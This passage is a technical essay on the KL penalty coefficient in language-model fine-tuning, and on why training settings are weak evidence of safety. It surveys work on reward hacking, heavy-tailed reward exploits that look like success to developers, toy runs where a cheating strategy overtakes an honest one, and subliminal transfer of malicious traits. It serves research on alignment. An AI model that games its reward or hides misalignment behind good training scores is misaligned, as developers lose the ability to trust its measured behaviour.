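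Small reward gaps can have enormous effects when β is low. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with a β of 0.001, which is common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by more than 10⁴³. At that setting, the best policy for both A and B would be safe almost always, though a real training run may stop well short of it.

If the two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and β has no effect on their relative odds. A grader that checked only whether code ran, not whether it was safe, could leave A at 99% and B at 10% at any β above zero. This is a simple case of Cho and colleagues' theorem about rewards unrelated to safety.

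### Why the KL distance is incomplete too

β depends heavily on context, and the KL distance is an imperfect substitute because it counts every kind of change, including changes nobody cares about.

Suppose training raises the share of a model's answers that open with a friendly phrase from 10% to 90%. This change alone produces a KL divergence of 1.76 nats. Suppose another model complied with a dangerous request 1% of the time before training and never does afterward. This change is clearly more important, but the divergence on that request is only 0.01 nats. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the average over all prompts is 0.00001 nats, which would be too small to detect in most measurements.

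A large change in the harmful direction can also produce only a small KL divergence. If compliance with a dangerous request rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, it becomes ten thousand times as common, but the divergence on that request is only about 0.08 nats.

There is still a good argument for using KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), points out that if an outcome is very unlikely under the reference model, a tight KL limit keeps it very unlikely after training, and that other common measures of distance do this less well. Their concern is that developers would like the trained model to stay close to people they trust, but the reference model is only an imperfect imitation of people.

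A trained model can be far from a trusted person in KL divergence even when both are close to the reference model. For example, the person might never take some disastrous action that the reference model takes 5% of the time. If the two otherwise behave the same, the person's divergence from the reference model is only about 0.05 nats. A trained model that copies the reference model exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the disastrous action.

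Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is widest in new situations. A good imitator that has no data on how people act in some situation can't rule out much, so it must give some probability to actions people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability while adding little KL. They proved that, in unprecedented situations, some policies with almost the highest possible reward are within a small KL distance of an idealised imitator, however safe the people being imitated were. More training data barely helps, because simple new situations keep coming up.

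No computer can run that idealised imitator, and in 2024 the researchers thought existing systems were too weak to show the full failure. However, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. The fine-tuned model exploited the probability that Mixtral gave to simple behaviours, and the researchers considered the results bad but not catastrophic.

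### When errors in the reward are extreme

So far the reward has been correct. In practice, it is a stand-in for what developers want, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can make up for the difference. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) They wrote the reward as the sum of two parts:

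U = V + X

U is the reward used in training, V is the true utility of the answer, and X is the error. The important factor is how often the reference model produces answers with very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding some value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Share returns are a standard example. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution.

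Suppose the chance of an error in the reward above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A model could behave like the reference model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer whose error exceeds t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward however large t is, while the KL distance shrinks toward zero as t grows. With t at 1,000, the model gives such an answer 1% of the time, and the distance is about 0.15 nats. With t at a million, it gives one in every 100,000 answers, and the distance is about 0.0003 nats.

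This works because the KL divergence needed to make a rare answer more common depends only on the logarithm of how rare it was. With a light tail, extreme answers are so rare that even the logarithm is large. For example, if the chance of an error above t fell as e⁻ᵗ, the same method would require about 10 nats in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, there are always policies with arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference model. If the true utility is light-tailed, these policies are hardly more useful than the reference model, because they so rarely behave differently from it. Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because the constant Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite in this case, so no best policy exists at any β. A developer who saw the high reward and tiny KL distance might conclude that training had been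 very successful.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL distance would both keep growing, which could still increase true utility. Capping the reward prevents the problem, though it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues also proved a much more reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, the true utility of the best policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero, so a lighter penalty is better in this case.

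They also tested two open reward models. A small one based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger Starling 7B scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not a useful exploit.

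This is fairly good evidence that the failure wasn't a practical problem for those reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about agents whose reward is money or another real-world quantity, since such quantities are often heavy-tailed. Even with light tails, optimizing hard against a reward model can make answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because real errors aren't independent of utility. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

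The Rényi divergence would detect the exploit, because it gives more weight than KL does to answers whose probability has risen a great deal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They proved that limiting it also limits how much a policy can inflate its reward when the tails are heavy but still fall off faster than any power of t. In the example above, where the tail is heavier than that, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from about 12 to 18 nats as t goes from a thousand to a million, while the KL distance falls almost to zero.

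### A limit on language drift is a limit on reward

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning can make that reasoning hard for people to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) studies training in which a program rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning. The paper defines language drift as the KL divergence with human language as the first argument and the model as the second, averaged over prompts. It proves that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward, so limiting drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach.

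To get the highest reward, a model must give the most likely correct answer every time, but people sometimes give other answers. As soon as the model stops giving one of those answers entirely, a divergence between its output and human language becomes infinite.

If people get a question with two possible answers right 60% of the time, a model that gets it right 90% of the time has drifted by 0.31 nats. At 99% the drift is 1.18 nats, and at 99.9% it is 2.09. A limit of 1.18 nats would cap the model's accuracy at 99%, which might be acceptable. But if people are right only 1% of the time, reaching 99% takes 4.5 nats. The same accuracy requires more drift on problems that people find hard, which are the ones developers most want models to solve.

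Sullivan and Koller don't establish how steep it is in practice, and they expect this to depend on the task. The drift can also be entirely in the answers, as in the example, leaving the reasoning as readable as before. They reply that if a model follows wrong human-style reasoning with correct answers, the words in the reasoning no longer mean what they used to. That is plausible for difficult problems, but it's an interpretation of the theorem, not part of the proof.

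Their experiments test whether reinforcement learning causes more drift than supervised fine-tuning, not the theorem about limiting drift. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with five random seeds for each method. For two of the models, the reasoning was harder for other language models to follow after reinforcement learning. For the third, which mostly needed to learn to stop after answering, there was almost no difference. The best evidence they cite for the theorem is DeepSeek's finding that discouraging a model from mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

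The theorem also doesn't apply directly to β, because the usual KL penalty measures distance from the reference model rather than from human language. Suppose people and the reference model both give some answer 5% of the time, and training reduces the model's probability of giving it to zero. The trained model is then only 0.05 nats from the reference model, but its language drift is infinite. Infinite drift can therefore be a much smaller change than it sounds.

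### The same training from different starting points

The formula for the best policy describes where training with a KL penalty would end if it ran to completion. Many developers now leave the penalty out, and the result then depends more on the path training takes. In 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used toy models to show how the same reinforcement learning can produce different results depending on how a model behaves at the start of training.

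In the simplest version, a model chooses between three strategies. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. At each step, training changes a strategy's score, which determines its probability, by an amount proportional to

p · (r − r̄)

where p is the strategy's current probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the model's average reward. The two good strategies have the same r, so the one with the higher p gets the larger boost. It then becomes more common still, and the next boost is larger again.

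Suppose the two good strategies start at 6% and 4%, and the bad one at 90%. Under this rule, by the time the bad strategy has fallen to 1%, the other two are at about 91% and 8%. If they had started at 4% and 6%, their final shares would be reversed. With a KL penalty at any β above zero, the best policy keeps the original ratio of 6 to 4 if the two good strategies earn equal rewards. So besides allowing the model to learn more about the task, setting β to zero turns a small initial difference into a large one in this toy model.

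The strategies may differ in something the reward doesn't measure. In another version, they are an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking. Both succeed equally often on the training task, but the misaligned one leads to bad behavior elsewhere. Geodesic started three runs with different mixtures of the two. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more of the aligned way of thinking behaved well outside the training task. Neither the settings nor the training curves would have distinguished that run from the others.

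The length of training matters when the rewards are unequal. In Geodesic's third example, an honest strategy solves 80% of tasks, and a cheating strategy earns the full reward every time. If both start out equally likely, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest strategy first, but switches to cheating with enough further training. Real training is less predictable because it uses random samples. Even from a good starting point, some runs sampled cheating early and learned it.

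Geodesic describes these models as illustrations and stresses that they don't prove language models behave this way. These simple models have three options and a single task, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. Still, there is some evidence of a similar tendency in larger models. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that two models of about 3 billion parameters have quite similar internal representations of different texts. He showed that when representations are this similar, part of each rewarded update makes the sampled tokens more likely in other contexts too, which strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

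### What a larger β does guarantee

If the reward, reference model and training method are fixed, the best policy under a larger β is at least as close to the reference model as the best policy under a smaller one. β scales the penalty for distance from the reference model, so raising it lowers the score of a distant policy more than that of a closer one.

A heavier KL penalty never moves the best policy further from the reference model. If it did, that policy's extra reward would have to at least equal the heavy penalty on its extra distance. The extra reward would then exceed the light penalty on the same distance, so the policy would also score higher under the light penalty than the supposed best policy there, which is a contradiction. The same result follows from Dymetman's formulas. In the table above, doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts A's distance from 0.009 to 0.006 nats and B's from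 1.58 to 0.41.

The effect of β also depends on the form of the KL penalty and how it is coded. A forward KL penalty, which puts the reference model first, gives a different formula for the best policy. With the same reward and the same β of 0.25, B would end up 78% safe instead of 86%. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been using something closer to the forward version by accident. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that one common estimate of the KL works correctly when it is subtracted from the reward, but has zero average effect on the model when it is added directly to the loss, the quantity that the training software minimises. A β of 1 should then do no more, on average, than a β of 0.05, although in experiments it sometimes made training unstable.

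The guarantee also assumes that each run reaches its optimal policy and that β stays constant, but some developers adjust β automatically during training.

Staying closer to the reference model is safer only if the reward would have made the model worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without fixing the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and the exponential in the formula amplifies both. If the spurious part were large enough to make the total reward favour the unsafe answer by 1, model A would fall from 99% safe to 93% with β at 0.5, and to 64% with β at 0.25. With the original reward, the smaller β made A slightly safer.

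## When developers adjust the setting in response to the model

Developers usually look at how the model behaves when they choose a setting. If it behaves badly, they increase a setting. The setting then both affects the behaviour and depends on it, so comparing finished models can make an effective setting look useless or even harmful. Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat.

### Friedman's thermostat

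A house with a good thermostat stays at 20 degrees all winter. The furnace burns a lot of fuel on cold days and little on mild ones. Someone who recorded only the fuel and the indoor temperature would find no relationship between them, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house.

Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation after that to the same room with a fairly good one. He started from the equation

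MV = Py

where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar changes hands), P is the price level and y is output. From 1988 to 1997 velocity rose, and the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. Velocity then fell, and the Fed let money grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low throughout. Money growth had more than doubled with little visible effect on prices, which Friedman took as evidence that the Fed was controlling them well.

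The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the quantity of money. If spending grows steadily while money growth jumps from 3.2% to 7.5%, velocity growth has to fall by about 4.3 points. This would happen whether the Fed was skilfully offsetting changes in the demand for money or money growth had no effect on spending.

The economist Nick Rowe retold the story with a car in a 2012 blog post, which the political scientist Henry Farrell quoted in the Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The position of the gas pedal and the slope of the road both change, but the speed doesn't, so the passenger could easily conclude that neither affects it. If the driver instead presses the pedal slightly too little when going uphill, the car slows down whenever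 the pedal is down, and the passenger might conclude that the pedal is a brake.

### Three training runs

Suppose the pull toward misconduct is 10, 20 and 30 units in three training runs. The pull could come from a flawed reward or a badly behaved starting model. Each unit of a safety setting removes one unit of misconduct. The developers see early signs of trouble and use the setting to offset 80% of the pull in each run.

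| Pull toward misconduct | Setting | Remaining misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 30 | 24 | 6 |

An outsider who fitted a line to these runs would conclude that each unit of the setting adds a quarter of a unit of misconduct, although each unit actually removes one unit of misconduct. If the developers had offset the entire pull, all three runs would have ended with no misconduct, and the setting would have appeared to have no effect.

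In this example, the setting is a perfect measure of alignment pressure. The training removed 8, 16 and 24 units of misconduct, so the run that behaves worst also received the most pressure. Anyone who judged the pressure from the finished models' behaviour would rank the runs in reverse order. But the setting is a perfect measure only if a unit of it has the same effect in every run. This isn't true of the KL coefficient when the runs have different rewards or reference models.

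In the table, the setting is always 0.8 times the pull, so no regression can separate their effects, even if developers measure the pull and control for it. Rowe argues that the same problem arises with the car, because the pedal and the hill always change together.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more optimistic in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). In his example, he measures the outdoor temperature each morning and adjusts his heating and cooling a bit sloppily. He shows that, with enough data, this sloppiness lets a regression on both the outdoor temperature and the adjustment recover the true effect of each. Similarly, suppose a fourth training run has a pull of 20, but the developers mistakenly enter 18 instead of 16. Its misconduct is 2 instead of 4, so the two extra units of the setting removed two units of misconduct.

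Rowe and Shalizi describe different errors. Rowe's driver misses the target speed because of gusts of wind, which affect the speed but not the pedal. Shalizi's errors are in the adjustment itself, so they amount to a small accidental experiment.

Shalizi's method also requires measuring the outdoor temperature, and outsiders almost never have a measurement of the pull. Without one, random errors in the setting help much less. Suppose there were many runs like the three in the table, and their settings also varied at random with a standard deviation of 5 units. Regressing misconduct on the setting alone would give an estimate that each unit removes about 0.2 units of misconduct, a fifth of the true effect. If the standard deviation were below about 3.3, the estimate would have the wrong sign, and a higher setting would appear to increase misconduct.

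### A controller for the KL coefficient

Some early reinforcement learning from human feedback used a literal thermostat. Because runs with the same β could end at quite different KL distances, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance for some experiments and had the training program adjust β at each step:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

next β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

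The 0.1 is the gain, which determines how strongly β responds to an error. If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 11, then e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, e reaches its limit of 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Repeating that for a hundred steps multiplies β by 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7. Spending a hundred steps at 8 nats or less divides it by about 7.5.

A high β at the end of such a run shows that the model kept moving away from its reference. It doesn't show that the developers were especially cautious, since they may have chosen the same target for every run. It also doesn't show how far the model moved, because the limit on e means that a hundred steps at 12 nats raise β by the same amount as a hundred steps at 30 nats.

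The controller also makes the KL distance less informative. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats when training it to write cheerful text. A final distance close to the 10-nat target mostly shows that the controller worked. β may be more informative here. If two runs start from the same reference model and end at the same distance from it, the one with the higher β probably had a reward that pushed the model away from the reference more strongly.

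In these runs, the developers choose the target, the gain and the starting value. β is then an intermediate value calculated during training, so strictly speaking it is no longer a training setting.

Controllers don't always work smoothly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which β started at 0.05 and the model moved a long way from its starting point. The KL penalty grew until it dominated the reward, which began to fall partway through training. Without KL control, the model earned a higher reward but ended up much further from its starting point.

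A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then pushed the model toward the lowest ratings it could get while still writing natural language. The researchers had asked people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce it whatever the starting text was. Staying close to the reference did not prevent this. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

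Researchers can also adjust the setting themselves in response to how the model behaves. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller, tried starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, which the researchers found often exploited the reward with repetitive text. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that they chose the starting value partly by its results. Some methods have no single β to report. For example, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each training example.

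### Multipliers that rise while a model is unsafe

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied a similar controller to safety in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer was and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it was. The cost model was meant to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They then trained the language model to maximize its helpfulness score while keeping its average cost below a limit.

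The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a weight on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

and the program updates λ as it goes along:

ln(next λ) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

Here α is a learning rate. λ rises while the model violates the limit and falls while it satisfies it. In the first round of training, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost had stayed 2 points above the limit, λ would have doubled in about 26 updates. The next doubling would have taken only about 13 more, because λ grows faster as it gets larger.

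At the best policy that satisfies the limit, the multiplier λ is roughly how much extra helpfulness reward the model could earn if the developers loosened the limit by one point. If the model would have met the limit anyway, λ falls toward zero. A low λ can therefore mean that the model was already safe, and a high one can mean that it had a strong tendency to cause harm. Neither shows how much the developers cared about safety. The limit they chose is a better indicator of that.

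Dai and colleagues put an open model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. The share of answers to their test prompts that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. β was 0.1 in every round and λ started at 1, then 0.5, then 1, so neither setting reflects the improvement. The limit on the average cost became stricter, going from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two. But this change is hard to interpret because the researchers trained a new cost model for each round, and a score of −3 may not mean the same thing in different cost models.

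Dai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.1, but the KL penalty's effective weight was 0.05. They put half of the penalty into the reward and half into the cost, and λ cancelled out of the penalty when they divided the combined total by 1 + λ. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the same coefficient penalised departures from three different models.

Other researchers have kept the adjustable multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that handle images as well as text, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also raises or lowers its multiplier to enforce a safety limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty, which would make the weight a training setting again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters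 unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answers, so the original model's training settings don't reflect this trade-off.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The thermostat example shows how a setting can affect an outcome without visibly correlating with it. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a correlation that used to be visible breaks down.

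The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when central banks were starting to set targets for the growth of money. According to *goodharts law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, the oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed most economic relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures of money that central banks had picked as targets. Goodhart remarked, as a humorous aside, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it for control.

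Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities rather than spurious correlations, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A model's refusal rate on some set of prompts could be an example. It might be a good guide to safety among models whose developers never looked at it. But if developers start training each model until it refuses 95% of those prompts, they may get models that refuse those prompts and few others.

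A measure can also break down for reasons other than targeting. M1, a narrow measure of money that includes cash and checking accounts, stopped predicting total spending in the early 1980s. Hetzel (2024), in *What the Fed Needs to Do to Control Inflation*, attributes this to computers, which made it almost free to move money electronically. When interest rates rose, people shifted their savings out of bank deposits, so M1 fell even though they had as much money available as before.

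Some statistical regularities also persist when people use them for control. The blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) gives the example of hand-washing, which is associated with lower rates of infectious disease. Governments can require cooks to wash their hands without destroying that relationship, because washing removes germs. Goodhart's law is a greater danger for indicators that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it.

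The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when they learn that policy has changed, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not predict the effects of another. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a central bank tried to create jobs by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear.

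According to the Lucas critique, an estimated relationship depends partly on the rule that policymakers follow. In the three training runs, developers offset 80% of the pull, and each unit of the setting went with an extra 0.25 units of misconduct. If they had offset only 50%, the settings and the remaining misconduct would both have been 5, 10 and 15. Each unit of the setting would then have gone with one extra unit of misconduct, even though it would still have removed one. An outsider who estimated the relationship from one company's models couldn't safely apply it to a company with a different rule.

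Lucas's argument centred on people changing their behaviour in anticipation of a policy. Nobody does that in that example, but developers might. Suppose a regulator noticed that models trained on more safety data behaved better, and required a safety-data fraction of at least 10%. Some developers could comply by adding thousands of nearly identical refusals, and the relationship that had justified the rule would weaken.

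### Observed and experimental variation

People can abuse the thermostat argument to explain away any missing correlation. The blog Information Transfer Economics (2017) objects that the argument isn't logically valid. Information Transfer Economics (2019) imagines a sceptic asking Friedman's ghost for evidence that monetary policy affects inflation. When the ghost finally produces some, the sceptic replies that this evidence would have been enough without the thermostat argument.

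This is a fair objection. The settings and misconduct in the table would look the same if there had been no pull and each unit of the setting had caused a quarter of a unit of misconduct. The thermostat example shows only that the correlation doesn't prove the setting is harmful. Rowe can be confident about the gas pedal because he already knows how cars work.

To find out how a setting works, researchers need experimental variation, meaning changes in the setting that are unrelated to the model's behavior. Observed variation includes all existing differences, even those that developers created in response to the model. Suppose researchers trained each of the three runs with pulls of 10, 20 and 30 twice, once with a setting of 4 and once with a setting of 8. The average misconduct would be 16 at the lower setting and 12 at the higher one, so raising the setting by four units would reduce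 misconduct by four units. Researchers could also assign settings at random across many runs, which would balance the pull across settings even if nobody could measure it.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing matched runs, which start from the same model and differ only in the setting, though they need several random seeds for each setting. If an adaptive controller adjusts β, they can vary the controller's target instead.

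Dai and colleagues' paper contains both kinds of variation. The rise and fall of λ during training is observed variation, since it responded to the model. But they also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Here a heavier weight did go with safer behaviour, as one would expect if the weight works. (Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but, in GPT-4's judgement, still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.)

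Central banks can't run many experiments. According to Hetzel's *What Remains of Milton Friedman's Monetarism?* (2017), Friedman instead searched history for monetary disturbances of "largely independent origin", meaning they weren't just a response to the economy. For example, he compared the American Civil War and the two world wars and found that the amount of money per unit of output was a consistent guide to prices, even though government budgets and union power varied a great deal. Hetzel acknowledges that this approach relies on judgement and that other researchers can't replicate it exactly.

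Accidents in training could serve the same purpose. A developer might copy a value of β from another project without checking whether it suited the model, or run out of money before finishing the safety training. Such cases are informative only if the accident didn't change anything else that mattered, and outsiders would rarely know whether it did.

Comparing developers doesn't avoid the problem, even with a lot of data. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* (2022) points out that snapshots of many drivers on many roads would still show no correlation between the gas pedal and speed. In the same way, adding more companies doesn't remove the bias if each one adjusts its settings to suit its own models. A company with a large safety-data fraction may be unusually careful, or it may have started with a model that was unusually hard to control. Comparing one company's models before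 and after a change is more convincing, but only if the earlier model's behavior didn't prompt the change.

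## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

Several groups have compared training runs that start from the same model and differ only in β. A larger β usually kept the model closer to the reference model, as expected from theory, but the effect on behaviour depended on the task, the training method and where the code applied the penalty.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to find out how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the people and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of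 them to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then trained language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

As a model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted well:

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks when ln d equals a/b − 1. Beyond that point, further training against the proxy makes the answers worse.

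The researchers then repeated the training with KL penalties of different sizes. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, at a point on the curve that a run without a penalty follows. Gao and colleagues compared this to stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the penalised models looked better than they were.

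In this experiment, the KL distance was more informative than β because it was enough to read the gold score off the curve. Working out the score from β also required knowing how long training had lasted. The researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the other settings of the training run), which they had mostly left at their defaults. They also tested the penalty with only one size of language model and one size of proxy.

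They also found a limit to what the KL distance can show. Best-of-n sampling is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. Its KL distance has a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers takes 5.9 nats of KL, and picking the best of 60,000 takes only 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing how much optimisation two different methods have applied, partly because it also counts changes unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score.

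Within one method, the KL distance was a good guide to the gold score. A curve fitted to best-of-n results for n up to 1,000 correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL distance.

### Delay at low β, stagnation at high β

A model can get worse with training even without a proxy reward. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a program that checked whether its final answers were right. The share of correct answers on the training problems rose steadily. But the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose and then fell, because it had learned patterns that worked only on the training problems.

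The researchers resumed training from a copy of the model saved just before the fall, with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and used that copy as the reference model. The three lower values only delayed the fall. At 1, the score neither fell nor improved. DeepSeek used 0.001 for its R1 model, so a developer who chose 0.1 might have seemed a hundred times as cautious, but in this experiment the score still fell at 0.1, a little later.

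The choice of reference model mattered too. When the researchers penalised departures from the original base model instead, performance fell quickly, probably because the base model was much worse at mathematics than the copy they were trying to preserve.

After 100 steps, raising β had drastically reduced the reverse KL divergence from the reference model, as expected, because the penalty targets it. The forward KL had fallen much less.

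Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL being "mode-seeking". A mode is a cluster of likely answers, such as those that use one method. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. If training leaves the model using algebra 99.9% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 2.76. If the share rises to 99.9999%, the reverse KL is still 0.69 nats, but the forward KL is 6.2. A reverse-KL penalty can therefore stay modest and bounded even when the model loses most of its reference's range.

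Their own remedy, which uses no penalty, is to add a correct answer written by the reference model to the answers that the model in training produces for each problem. This kept the older methods in the training data and prevented the fall in the competition score.

These results concern competition mathematics, not safety. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, although the researchers averaged over 32 answers to each. Something similar could plausibly happen in safety, with a model keeping one way of refusing and losing the others it would need in less familiar situations.

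### A sweep on trait transfer

The clearest evidence in favour of the coefficient comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how one model can pick up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any visible traces of the instruction from the sequences, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of them. They then asked the copy eight open-ended questions, 20 times each, and had a larger model judge the answers.

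Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 29.6%. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a KL penalty at five different weights, and also with a penalty aimed only at the malicious trait. The table shows averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations.

| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% ± 2.4 | 99.9% |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% ± 1.1 | 99.2% |
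| KL, weight 1 | 20.1% ± 3.8 | 96.4% |
| KL, weight 1.5 | 13.6% ± 3.9 | 93.4% |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9% ± 5.2 | 91.1% |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6% ± 3.2 | 87.6% |
| Targeted | 6.5% ± 5.3 | 99.9% |

The KL weights alone were enough to put the first six rows in the right order. In those rows, as in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the penalty protected a well-behaved starting model from harmful data. Under those conditions, with everything else fixed, the KL weight was a good guide to behaviour.

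The researchers also tested a targeted penalty. They first gave the original model various malicious and neutral instructions, recorded how likely it was to give each of a fixed set of answers, and used these probabilities to calculate a score that separated the malicious instructions from the neutral ones. During fine-tuning, they recalculated the score every five steps and applied a penalty only when it left a narrow band around its original value. This prevented most of the misalignment without reducing accuracy, because the model was free to change in every other way. The KL penalty, by contrast, discouraged all change, including learning the number task.

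The model with the targeted penalty and the one with no protection both have a KL weight of zero. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the same way with no penalty, and only 0.6% of its answers were misaligned. With a KL weight of zero, the rate of misaligned answers was therefore 29.6%, 6.5% or 0.6%, depending on the model and what else the developers had done.

A drawback of the targeted penalty is that developers have to know which trait they are worried about. The targeted penalty may also be no safer than the KL penalty. The KL penalty with a weight of 5 had a lower misaligned rate, but the standard deviations are so wide that the order could easily reverse with different seeds. The difference in accuracy, about 12 points, is much less likely to be due to chance.

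### One coefficient, four penalties

The same β can apply different penalties in different training programs. A language model can give far too many different answers for anyone to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the model happens to produce. For each token, let r be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The two most common estimates are

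K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

Both estimators are right on average, but K3 is usually less noisy. Programmers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares all four combinations on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
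|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

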